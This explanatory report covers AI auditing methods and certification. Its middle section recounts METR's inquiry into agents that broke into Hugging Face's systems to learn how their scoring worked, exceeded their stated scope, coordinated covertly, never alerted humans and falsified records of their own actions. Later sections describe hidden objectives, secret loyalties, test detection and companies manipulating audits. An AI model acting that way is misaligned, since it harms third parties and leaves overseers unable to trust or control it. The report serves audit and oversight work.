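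The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test of a competing product on the same photographs. Over a wide range of thresholds, that software found every volunteer in the database and made no false matches. Such comparisons are a strength of black-box tests, since a buyer can choose the better product without knowing why it is better.

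The findings alone did not change what the police did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had successfully lobbied to use a system known to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only shortly before the results came out. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy commissioner called it disappointing that nobody had mentioned the bias earlier.

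The laboratory's photographs were also better than many that police use. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a blog post based on a Guardian article, says that police inspectors found officers uploading photographs that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectors reported in November 2026 that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

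### Causes, rare failures and future versions

A paired test can show that changing an applicant's sex changes the score, but not whether the vendor intended this or the tool learned it from past hiring decisions. Buolamwini and Gebru had a similar difficulty with face-analysis software. They suspected that poorer photographs from some African parliaments might explain the errors, so they looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were good and people's skin types varied widely. The gap in error rates between darker and lighter skin remained, but they could not tell whether skin colour itself caused the errors or whether the training data contained too few faces with other features common among darker-skinned women. The company needs to know the cause to fix the fault, and a court may need to know whether anyone acted deliberately.

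Rare failures can escape even a large test. If an auditor runs *N* random queries and finds no fault, Le Merrer and colleagues take this to mean that the fault rate is typically below 1/*N*. That is optimistic, because an auditor would still see no faults about 37% of the time if the true rate were exactly 1/*N*. The auditor can claim with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*N*. After 1,000 clean queries, a tool that scores a million applications could still get about 3,000 of them wrong. Random queries are even less likely to find faults that appear only when someone deliberately provokes them, because ordinary inputs almost never contain the trigger.

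The result also applies only to the version that the auditor tested. According to the trade publication Biometric Update, Britain's police database used version 5.5 of its face-search software when version 5.9 was already on sale. The manufacturer said its upgrades had greatly reduced bias, but the laboratory's figures can't be used to check that claim. Updates can also make a system worse, and the owner of an online service can change it overnight without telling anyone. Le Merrer points out that audit methods commonly assume the model stays the same from one query to the next. Some systems also behave differently when they detect a test, and more queries of the same kind may not reveal this.

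### Outside researchers and the law

Auditors who work without a company's permission often have to break its terms of service, which commonly ban scraping and fake accounts. Le Merrer and colleagues examined French law and concluded that these auditors risk prosecution, whatever they find, unless the law or the platform grants them a right to audit. In the United States, researchers have also worried about the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law.

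A Bobby audit can show a court a clear violation of a clear rule, but it often needs real data. An auditor who tests a job site with CVs found online is processing personal data, and a judge may refuse to consider the results if the CVs' owners did not consent. Sherlock audits can use invented data, but courts are likely to give less weight to conclusions from a surrogate model, and Le Merrer and colleagues think these audits are mostly useful for whistleblowing.

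French law is more favourable to paired tests. Testers deceive the employer or landlord, which would normally count against their evidence, but a court ruled in June 2002 that judges could not reject it for that reason. Discrimination is now an offence under French criminal law even if the victim applied only to expose it.

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which the European Parliament approved in July 2022, was meant to help outside researchers. Rottembourg expected it to give accredited experts and academics more access to large platforms, which could no longer object by citing their terms of service. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted Britain's online safety regulator to be able to penalise platforms that actively disrupt independent audits. Neither measure was designed for hiring software that one company sells to another. A researcher in France could still send paired CVs to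 the bank, but would learn only who got an interview. The researcher would not see the scores or know whether the tool or the bank's recruiters caused any difference.

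## What more does access inside the company show?

An auditor who could read the hiring tool's source code might find the five extra points for premium profiles in an afternoon, without first guessing that the profile mattered. Emails and meeting notes might show who proposed the bonus and whether anyone objected. But if the vendor had trained the tool on past hiring decisions, the code would contain no rule about premium profiles, and the auditor would have to study the model and its training data.

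### From model weights to staff interviews

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes white-box, grey-box and outside-the-box access. With white-box access, an auditor can examine a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its activations (the intermediate values it computes for each input) and its gradients (which show how much the output would change if an input or weight changed slightly). Grey-box access gives a partial view, such as the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. Outside-the-box access covers related material such as source code, training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

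Gradients speed up the search for failures. A colour photograph of 200 by 200 pixels consists of 120,000 numbers. To find out which of them most affect a face-recognition system, a black-box auditor could change each number slightly and run the system 120,000 times. An auditor with gradients gets the same information from one calculation that takes about as long as a few runs. Attackers developed some of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients from open models, then trying the attacks on the closed ones.

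Activations, the numbers a model computes internally, can provide evidence that a fault is absent, which is hard to get from outputs. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot tailors its answers to users' politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and look for signs of pandering. An auditor with access to activations can train a simple classifier to guess each user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent users' politics and so can't tailor its answers to them. A better classifier might still succeed, and Casper and colleagues admit that methods for interpreting models are imperfect.

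Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples. Developers use it to teach models to refuse harmful requests, but the model often keeps the ability to fulfil them, and fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo the safeguards. An auditor who fine-tunes a model can therefore learn what someone who stole it could make it do. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to test versions without safeguards, to see how bad things could get if the safeguards failed.

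Training data can reveal the source of a fault. Researchers who examined widely used datasets found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. The hiring tool's data might show that employers had favoured premium members for years. Internal test results show an auditor what the company has already tested, so the auditor can look elsewhere.

Incident reports, release checklists, records of disputed decisions and board minutes show how a company handles risk. Interviews show whether staff follow the written procedures, and can reveal things nobody wrote down.

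*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box tests because they show how a system would behave in practice, work on any kind of model, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. These are good reasons to include black-box tests in every audit, but the paper calls the tests only the minimum and leaves open when an auditor needs more.

When Casper and colleagues wrote, most of the publicly known voluntary outside audits of closed models had been black-box. At the end of 2025, Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators still had only black-box access. A few had seen internal documents and chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, test internal models with access to their chains of thought and review non-public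 evidence, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. Chains of thought are much easier to read than activations, but they are fallible evidence. Casper and colleagues warn that the reasons language models give for their decisions often differ from how the models reached those decisions.

### Why audit the whole company?

Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier developers to check the company's claims, and to judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. They propose four categories of risk:

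- Intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, fraud or the development of biological weapons.
- Unintended behaviour, such as an AI system that permanently deletes critical files.
- Failures of information security, such as the theft of model weights or customer data.
- Emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on chatbots or encouragement of self-harm.

This list covered every case among the latest 300 in the AI Incident Database that involved frontier AI and did serious harm. It deliberately leaves out slower changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI. California's and New York's laws on frontier AI omit the fourth category, and company policies cover it only in part.

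An audit can be right about the system it examined but still give a false picture of the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. An auditor might approve a company's public chatbot without learning of an internal research model with far wider permissions. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may help with it once other software has split the job into many small steps. The company may secure its public service but protect its model weights poorly, so that a thief could run the model without any safeguards. At least two frontier developers have had research secrets stolen. The company may also change a system's settings after the audit.

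The lead auditor should look at computing hardware and governance as well as models. If a company's records don't account for all its computing power, it may be training or running something the auditor doesn't know about. Governance includes who may approve a release, how the company responds to incidents and whether staff feel free to raise concerns. Reviewing it also helps the auditor judge how far to trust the company's other documents.

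### Four AI Assurance Levels

Few audits could cover all this, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels that tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level and duration | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Example of a conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited: weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with chains of thought and with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says, including that it has disclosed the relevant systems | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks |
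| 2, moderate: months or more | Part of the internals of key systems; samples of training data and logs; safety decisions and past incidents; staff in several departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests, and staff followed the release rules for this system |
| 3, high: several years | All models and training data; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works, the hardware is sound and at least one auditor is honest and competent | No undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size |
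| 4, very high: continuous | All of this, plus logs that reveal tampering, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has an unknown way to defeat the checks | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat |

Level 1 can catch mistakes and level 2 can also catch sloppy practice, but a company that set out to deceive the auditor would probably succeed at either level. Level 3 should expose most concealment. Level 4 borrows from arms treaty verification and is meant for parties that don't trust each other at all, such as the United States and China in an agreement on AI safety.

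In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the highest level that audits had reached in practice. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach it, and acknowledged that people in some other fields would not call such a light examination an audit. They recommended level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible, but they thought that with heavy investment level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year.

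By one very rough estimate, a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. METR's work with four companies in 2026 went beyond a level 1 audit of a single system, but it fell far short of the full access and years of oversight that define level 3.

### METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. An outsider with only the public API could not have tested it.

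OpenAI let two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed anything. OpenAI chose the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well OpenAI was conducting its own investigation.

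The agents were supposed to work separately on ExploitGym, a test in which each had to break into a program through one specified flaw. This was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40% of the programs. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared software store, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Many looked for ways to cheat the scoring program. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's report did not include the number of agents that took part, but the company confirmed METR's figure, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

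The agents' chains of thought suggested that they had ignored their limits rather than misunderstood them. Evidence of the break-in alone could not show which they had done. One agent wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." METR found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but no case in which one did so.

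The findings changed as the investigators got more data. They started their first visit with about 80 transcripts, which recorded each agent's actions and reasoning, and ended it with about 285. They then traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and found that most of those agents were missing from the set. OpenAI repeated the check and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It supplied more for the third visit, bringing the total to about 1,300. METR discovered only then that agents had falsified records of their own actions, so that a transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. This had happened in at least 96 transcripts, though every case METR found was a small, obvious test. METR would have missed the falsification if the inquiry had ended after the two days originally planned.

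METR checked the final set by picking 100 messages at random and looking for their authors, and it found all but one. It concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity. That is a little too confident, because one miss in 100 is compatible with nearly 5% of the activity being missing from the set. Because individual transcripts also had gaps, METR could see just over 90% of the activity.

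OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model, so METR could not rerun it under different conditions to test what had caused its behaviour. Most transcripts were too long for people to read. The investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Sol made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and they could not rule out that it had lied.

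A reader of the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that this method would fail if the models were scheming together. The objection matters most for METR's finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people, because that finding depends heavily on what GPT-5.6 Sol reported. It matters less for the number of attackers, which OpenAI confirmed.

OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's published report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from chains of thought. The private version included more than 100. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

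METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of AI models during the six days. Even without the investigators' time, that sum falls within the range that Brundage and colleagues gave for a whole level 1 audit. METR took no fee, but OpenAI supplied the model usage free, so it controlled a resource that the investigation of its own conduct depended on. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, also points out that the free usage was of a model from the same family as those in the attack.

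The inquiry doesn't fit neatly into any of the four levels. The investigators had detailed incident records and spoke to nine researchers, much as in a level 2 audit, but they had less access to the main model than level 1 requires. Most of what they learned came from records and chains of thought, without the white-box methods that Casper and colleagues emphasised. Those methods might have helped answer the questions about causes and training that the inquiry left open.

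### Trade secrets, security and delay

In 2021, while lobbying on the European Union's draft AI law, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Developers have a better argument against access in the risk of leaks. A competitor could profit from details of how a company trains its models, and a criminal with a copy of a model's weights could remove its safeguards.

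Auditors can examine weights without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues suggest an API that would let auditors run white-box tests on the company's servers. The auditors could develop their tests on a mock model, and the company would then run them on the real one. It is hard to decide which results are safe to release, because some combinations of weights and activations would let an auditor reconstruct parts of the model. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides' secrets during a test, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

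Auditors can also work on the company's premises, as METR did at OpenAI. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving auditors company computers that record what they do, and splitting them into teams that each see only part of the sensitive material. Contracts can make auditors liable for leaks.

Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. They concede that, without legal backing, a company may find it harder to enforce its rules on auditors than on its own staff. Attackers also target auditors. In 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. The risk of such attacks is a reason to have auditors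 examine data inside the company instead of sending it to them.

Publication can also expose secrets. METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies it worked with, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence it published. This protects trade secrets, but readers have to trust METR's account of anything a company held back.

Audits may delay releases, which is a serious objection in an industry where companies race to put out new models. Brundage and colleagues propose examining slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, so that auditors can concentrate on what is new before a release. Independent mediators would settle disputes over access quickly. If a company still refused access without good reason, the auditor would count the refusal against it.

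The Hugging Face inquiry took 25 days from the first draft to publication, partly because the investigators needed more data and OpenAI reviewed each version. OpenAI said that assembling all the data METR first requested would take much more time. It also could not readily supply the times of individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. Better records would have saved some of this work. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation.

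## How can an auditor know that the system tested is the system in use?

An audit describes a system at one time and under test conditions, but the system may behave differently in everyday use. The best-known case is Volkswagen, which from 2009 sold diesel cars in the United States that passed the official laboratory test for nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on public roads, in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation.

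On the road, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit of 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit on most routes.

The Volkswagens' software recognised when a car was being tested in a laboratory and ran the emission controls fully only then. Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update them, but California's air regulator retested them and found they still emitted too much. The company admitted the deception in September 2015 and said about 11 million of its cars worldwide had the software.

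The researchers compared road measurements with laboratory results, which didn't require seeing the code. The BMW's results made it hard to argue that no diesel could meet the limit in ordinary traffic. An auditor of an AI system likewise needs data from real use to compare with the test results.

In the hiring-tool example, the vendor could give the auditor one version and the bank another, or retrain the tool a month after the audit. The tool could also process the auditor's applications differently from real ones, much as the Volkswagens ran differently during the laboratory test. AI models can sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it. Comparing software versions helps only with the first two problems. It would not have exposed the cheating in the Volkswagens, because the same program ran in the laboratory and on the road.

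A company can save a lot of money by substituting another system for the one tested. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists several ways an AI service may differ from the advertised one, including a smaller model at busy times, a compressed version of the right model, less time for reasoning, and a stored answer to a similar question. The developer may not know about the substitution, because a routing service between developer and user could secretly swap in a cheaper model (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026).

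### Fingerprints

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short number calculated from a file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody has a practical way to make two files with the same fingerprint. The auditor calculates the tool's fingerprint on the day of the audit and prints it in the report. Anyone who later has the file can repeat the calculation and check whether the result matches the one in the report.

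The fingerprint has to cover everything that affects the result. If it covered only the model's weights, the vendor could use ordinary code to add five points to premium profiles' scores after the model runs, and the fingerprint would still match.

The bank has a harder problem because it uses the tool over the internet and never sees the file. Le Merrer describes a way around this. While the auditor still has access to the model, they choose a set of "key inputs" and record the answers. Later they send the same inputs to the live service, and a different answer shows that the model has changed. For the hiring tool, good key inputs would be applications that score just above or below the bank's cut-off, because even a small change to the model is likely to move some of them across it.

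Language models are harder to check this way because they often answer the same question differently each time. Some methods therefore compare the model's internal numbers instead of its words. MATS, a research training programme, lists one called Activation-DiFR, which can tell a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly after two tokens (words or word fragments). But Song notes that such methods work only for someone who has the weights, the full text the model received and the random numbers it used. An auditor with inside access might have all of these, but a customer of a closed model does not.

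### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing the model. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain the main parts. For a typical system, the steps are:

1. The company publishes a commitment to its model. This is a fingerprint that also allows the company to prove facts about parts of the model later.
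2. It runs the model on a customer's request and commits to the intermediate numbers too.
3. It proves that those numbers follow from the model and the request.
4. The customer or auditor checks the proof against the published commitment.

Most of the work is in the third step. A language model mainly multiplies large tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. A method called sumcheck reduces a claim about a sum of 2*ⁿ* terms to *n* short rounds, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. In each round, the company sends a polynomial, a formula such as 3*x*² + 5*x* + 1, and the checker tests it at a random point.

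A company that lies about the sum has to send a wrong polynomial somewhere. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at most at *d* points. Solberg (2026) describes *Sable*, a proof system in which the checker's random point is one of about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so a wrong polynomial almost never passes. A hash of the proof so far can supply the random points, so the company and the checker don't have to be online at the same time.

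Proofs have become much cheaper in two years:

| System | Model | Time on one graphics processor per 1,000 tokens | Size of proof | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion weights | 392 seconds | Under 0.2 MB | Yes |
| Sable (November 2026) | 32 billion weights | 23 seconds | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | 400 billion weights, 16 billion in use for any one token | 9 seconds | 19 MB | Yes |

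The systems ran on different hardware and prove somewhat different things, so their times are only roughly comparable. By default, Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, proves only the most likely next token after a text of 1,024 tokens, while Sable proves a whole reply. Producing a proof still takes far longer than running the model. Solberg reports that Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long, and Song reports 71 to 93 times for FlashProve.

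A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs about 6.4 cents. Proving every answer would be too expensive for most services, but an auditor could demand proofs for a random sample after the company has given the answers. If 1% of answers came from another model, 300 proofs would have a 95% chance of detecting it and would cost about $19. Sable is suitable for such audits only when the model's weights are already public, because about 20,000 proofs would reveal them.

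A more serious limitation is that Sable and FlashProve prove a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary servers round numbers slightly differently from run to run. Unless the company serves that version to its customers, the proof is about a different system from the one they use. The whole-number version also loses some quality. In Solberg's tests on the 32-billion-weight model, it chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time and scored 81.8% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, compared with 83.2% for the original.

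Song proposes leaving the company's servers unchanged and proving randomly chosen parts of the calculation, with an allowance for rounding. But at the default settings, a company could replace just under half the tokens in every reply and still pass. Reducing that allowance to a tenth would make the proofs take about 6.6 times as much work. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also checks only part of the calculation. Its commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a model with seven billion weights, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof.

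Companies can also use special chips that certify which program they ran. These are fast, but Xia and colleagues note that users have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

This kind of proof does not show whether a model is good, since a company can prove a biased model's answers as easily as a fair one's. The proof becomes useful to the bank when its commitment matches the one in the audit report. Similarly, Le Merrer points out that proving a company trained a model fairly does not show that it ever used that model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) helps connect the audit to the model in use by proving how a committed model performs on inputs the auditor chose, without giving the auditor the weights. For 512 tokens, the proofs took between 16 seconds for a small model and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion weights.

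### Expiry and continuous monitoring

When a company updates its system, the fingerprint stops matching and the audit no longer describes the system people use. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* mentions a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook during which the platform's algorithm changed without notice.

Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want every conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when any of those conditions is no longer met. A report on the hiring tool might apply only to one fingerprint, one cut-off score and applicants similar to those in the test. It would lapse if the tool were replaced by a new version, or if the bank decided to use it for a very different kind of job.

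If every small update required a complete new audit, companies would either stop improving their systems or stop commissioning audits. Brundage and colleagues therefore want to supplement periodic governance reviews with reviews after major releases or serious incidents, and with automatic monitoring of whatever changes fast, such as the system's settings and answers.

For the hiring tool, monitoring could be simple. Each night, a program resubmits 150 applications that the auditor selected at random and compares the decisions with those on file. If an update has changed 2% of all decisions, this check has a 95% chance of detecting it. When the program finds a change, it can repeat the full comparison of women and men and call in a person only if the gap has changed. Some certificates require new tests every quarter, but a vendor that updates its tool weekly would release about 13 versions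 in that time.

Monitoring should also cover real applicants. The bank can record how many women and men the tool selects each month and give the figures to the auditor. A difference from the test results gives the auditor a reason to investigate, as the road measurements did with the Volkswagens. It does not prove deception, because the mix of applicants may have changed.

### When the company alters its answers

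Companies can also give auditors special treatment without changing the system. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta had tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements in its public advertisement library. Meta then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent advertisements it found, so the regulators saw a cleaner platform than users did.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor who relies only on a company's official test interface cannot detect when the company alters just enough answers to pass. The proof assumes that the company knows the auditor's questions and the measure the auditor will calculate. In that case, the auditor learns nothing reliable about the service behind the interface.

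Altering very few answers can be enough to hide a violation from an auditor. Suppose an auditor submits 200 applications from women and 200 from men, and the gap in selection rates is one percentage point above the permitted maximum. Each altered answer moves one group's rate by half a point, so two can bring the gap down to the limit.

The auditor can include control questions whose true answers they already know from another source. With five of these, each having an 80% chance of looking like an ordinary question to the company, the probability of catching the two altered answers is

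1 − (1 − 0.8 × 2/400)⁵ ≈ 2%

Researchers have looked for better defences, and each rests on assumptions that an auditor would have to check:

- **A second source.** The auditor resubmits applications that the bank has already scored in normal use and compares the results. This assumes that the bank's records are genuine and that the tool has not legitimately changed since.
- **Prior knowledge.** *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) has the auditor compare the answers with what they already know about likely ones. It makes the cautious assumption that the company sees all the questions at once and recognises them as a test. But the auditor's knowledge helps only if the company doesn't know exactly what it is.
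- **Binding answers.** *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) assumes that the company can never change an answer once it has given it, and that the auditor knows what type of model it uses. Each answer then rules out some models. The auditor continues until all the models that remain have nearly the same gap, so a later switch among them cannot matter much.
- **Hidden questions.** *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* has the company answer a large pool of questions in advance, and the auditor retrieves some of the answers without revealing which. This assumes that a regulator can make the company take part.

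The paper's formula shows how much hidden questions can help. If the auditor secretly draws the 400 applications from a pool of 2,000, altering 220 answers would give the company at least a 95% chance of passing. The same five control questions would then expose it 37% of the time. But 220 is a sufficient number, not necessarily the minimum, so the company might pass with fewer alterations and a lower risk of exposure. Small groups also remain hard to protect. In one of the paper's experiments, the smallest group made up 8% of the pool, and even 50 control questions rarely exposed the company.

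A company can still behave well on every case in the audit and then change how it treats other cases. *Fairness Auditing* proves that every case the auditor leaves out gives the company some room to do this, and that larger audits bring diminishing returns. Its proofs cover a single audit followed by a certificate, so they support checking again.

Unannounced tests make it harder for the company to recognize an auditor's queries. The bank could mix the auditor's applications with real ones, at times the vendor can't predict, and the auditor could later submit the same applications openly. If the two sets of scores differ, the vendor would need to explain why. Le Merrer warns that even auditors who pose as ordinary users cannot prove that they were treated as ordinary users, and cites the Volkswagen case.

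### Hidden objectives and secret loyalties

A model can pass all these checks and still have an unnoticed objective if that objective affects its behaviour only in situations the auditor never tried. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether auditors could find such an objective. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the automatic scoring used to train language models, and to hide this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was.

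Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model questions through an API, and didn't find it. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from the effect of skill, but the result supports the view of Casper and colleagues that black-box access is not enough.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with an AI investigator. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. The investigator, a small model from 2025, could make ten guesses about each. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied text openings for the target to continue. This tool needed no access to the target's internals.

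Tools that read the model's internal numbers did worse than that, and one reduced the success rate to 22.3%. This qualifies the earlier result but doesn't contradict it, because none of the tools gave the investigator the training data that three of the human teams had. The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The best tool found over 80% of the behaviours that models had learned from written descriptions, but helped little with the most resistant models that had learned from examples.

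Secret loyalties are the hidden behaviour closest to loyalty as CNIL and Besse and colleagues discussed it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, define a secret loyalty as training that makes a model covertly advance a particular party's interests while appearing to work normally. They built models of three sizes that favoured one politician under narrow conditions, then tried to detect this with five fixed black-box methods, ranging from direct questions to prompts that supply the start of the model's answer.

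The methods found nothing when the auditor did not know whom the model favoured, even if the auditor knew the conditions. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best method succeeded in 5 of 30 attempts (17%). An auditor could test every plausible beneficiary, but testing 100 beneficiaries under 50 sets of conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would require 100,000 conversations.

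Auditors who suspect that a model is loyal to a particular politician also need a comparison. In automated audits where the auditor knew the politician and the conditions, the smallest model trained to be loyal showed that behaviour in 40% of conversations, but the original model, without that training, gave answers that looked loyal in 70%. Comparing the suspected politician with others helped. On the medium-sized model, three of four automatic scores distinguished the real beneficiary from the alternatives.

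Checks of the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had an AI model rate 100 randomly chosen training conversations for signs of trouble. When one training conversation in eight was planted, five of the seven that got the highest rating were planted. When one in 32 was planted, one of the three that got the highest rating was planted. A single correct warning can be enough to start an investigation, but this last result rests on only one. Lamerton and Roger also caution that attackers may be able to write training data that passes such a check, and they recommend trying white-box methods, which their experiments did not include.

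## What does a certificate attest, and how is it earned?

Few banks could test a hiring tool as thoroughly as the auditors in the last three sections, so most would ask the vendor for a certificate. A certificate records somebody else's judgement, so its value depends on what the certifier examined and who checks the certifier.

### From the standard to the accreditation body

Suppose the vendor wants a certificate against ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, procedures and records an organisation uses to control its work on AI. Responsibility for the certificate is divided as follows.

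| Who | What they answer for | Who checks them |
|---|---|---|
| ISO and the IEC | The text of the standard | National standards bodies, which comment and vote on drafts |
| The vendor | Running its management system as the standard requires | The certifier |
| The certifier | The audit, and the decision to issue, suspend or withdraw the certificate | An accreditation body |
| The accreditation body | Its finding that the certifier is competent and impartial | Other accreditation bodies, through peer evaluation |

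*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by experts at Germany's accreditation body, describes how accreditation works in Europe. Each EU country has a single accreditation body, a non-profit that acts as a public authority and oversees private certifiers. The United States has several private accreditation bodies, including the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB).

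A certifier can sell certificates for an ISO standard without being accredited, so the bank should look for the accreditation body's mark as well as the certifier's. If the bank suspects a careless audit, it can complain to the certifier and then to the accreditation body. The accreditation body can suspend the certifier's accreditation, but neither complaint would get the bank its money back.

A certificate can concern an organisation's way of working, a product or a person's skills. Certifiers follow ISO/IEC 17021-1 for management systems, ISO/IEC 17065 for products and ISO/IEC 17024 for people. According to Jacobs and colleagues, a body accredited only under ISO/IEC 17021-1 lacks the competence to assess technical systems. ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers follow that standard, so the bank can't assume that the certifier was qualified to judge the tool's scores. The bank learns even less about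 the tool from a personal certificate, which shows only that somebody has the training or experience to do a job.

### How the vendor earns an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

The vendor starts by proposing the scope, which is the part of its business that the certificate will cover. It might choose "development and operation of the hiring tool" and leave out the job site that sells premium profiles. The auditor could question this scope, but if it stood, the bank would hold a certificate that didn't cover the vendor's main conflict of interest.

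The vendor then does a gap analysis, comparing what it already does with what the standard requires. ISO/IEC 42001 requires an AI policy, named responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and an assessment of how each system could affect people and society. An annex lists 38 controls, such as keeping records of where training data came from. The vendor can omit a control if it justifies this in writing. Suppose the analysis shows that engineers test every release for differences in results between women and men, but nobody records who approved the release, and nobody has assessed the tool's effects on applicants. The vendor fixes both gaps, lets the new procedures run for a few months, audits itself and has its managers review the results.

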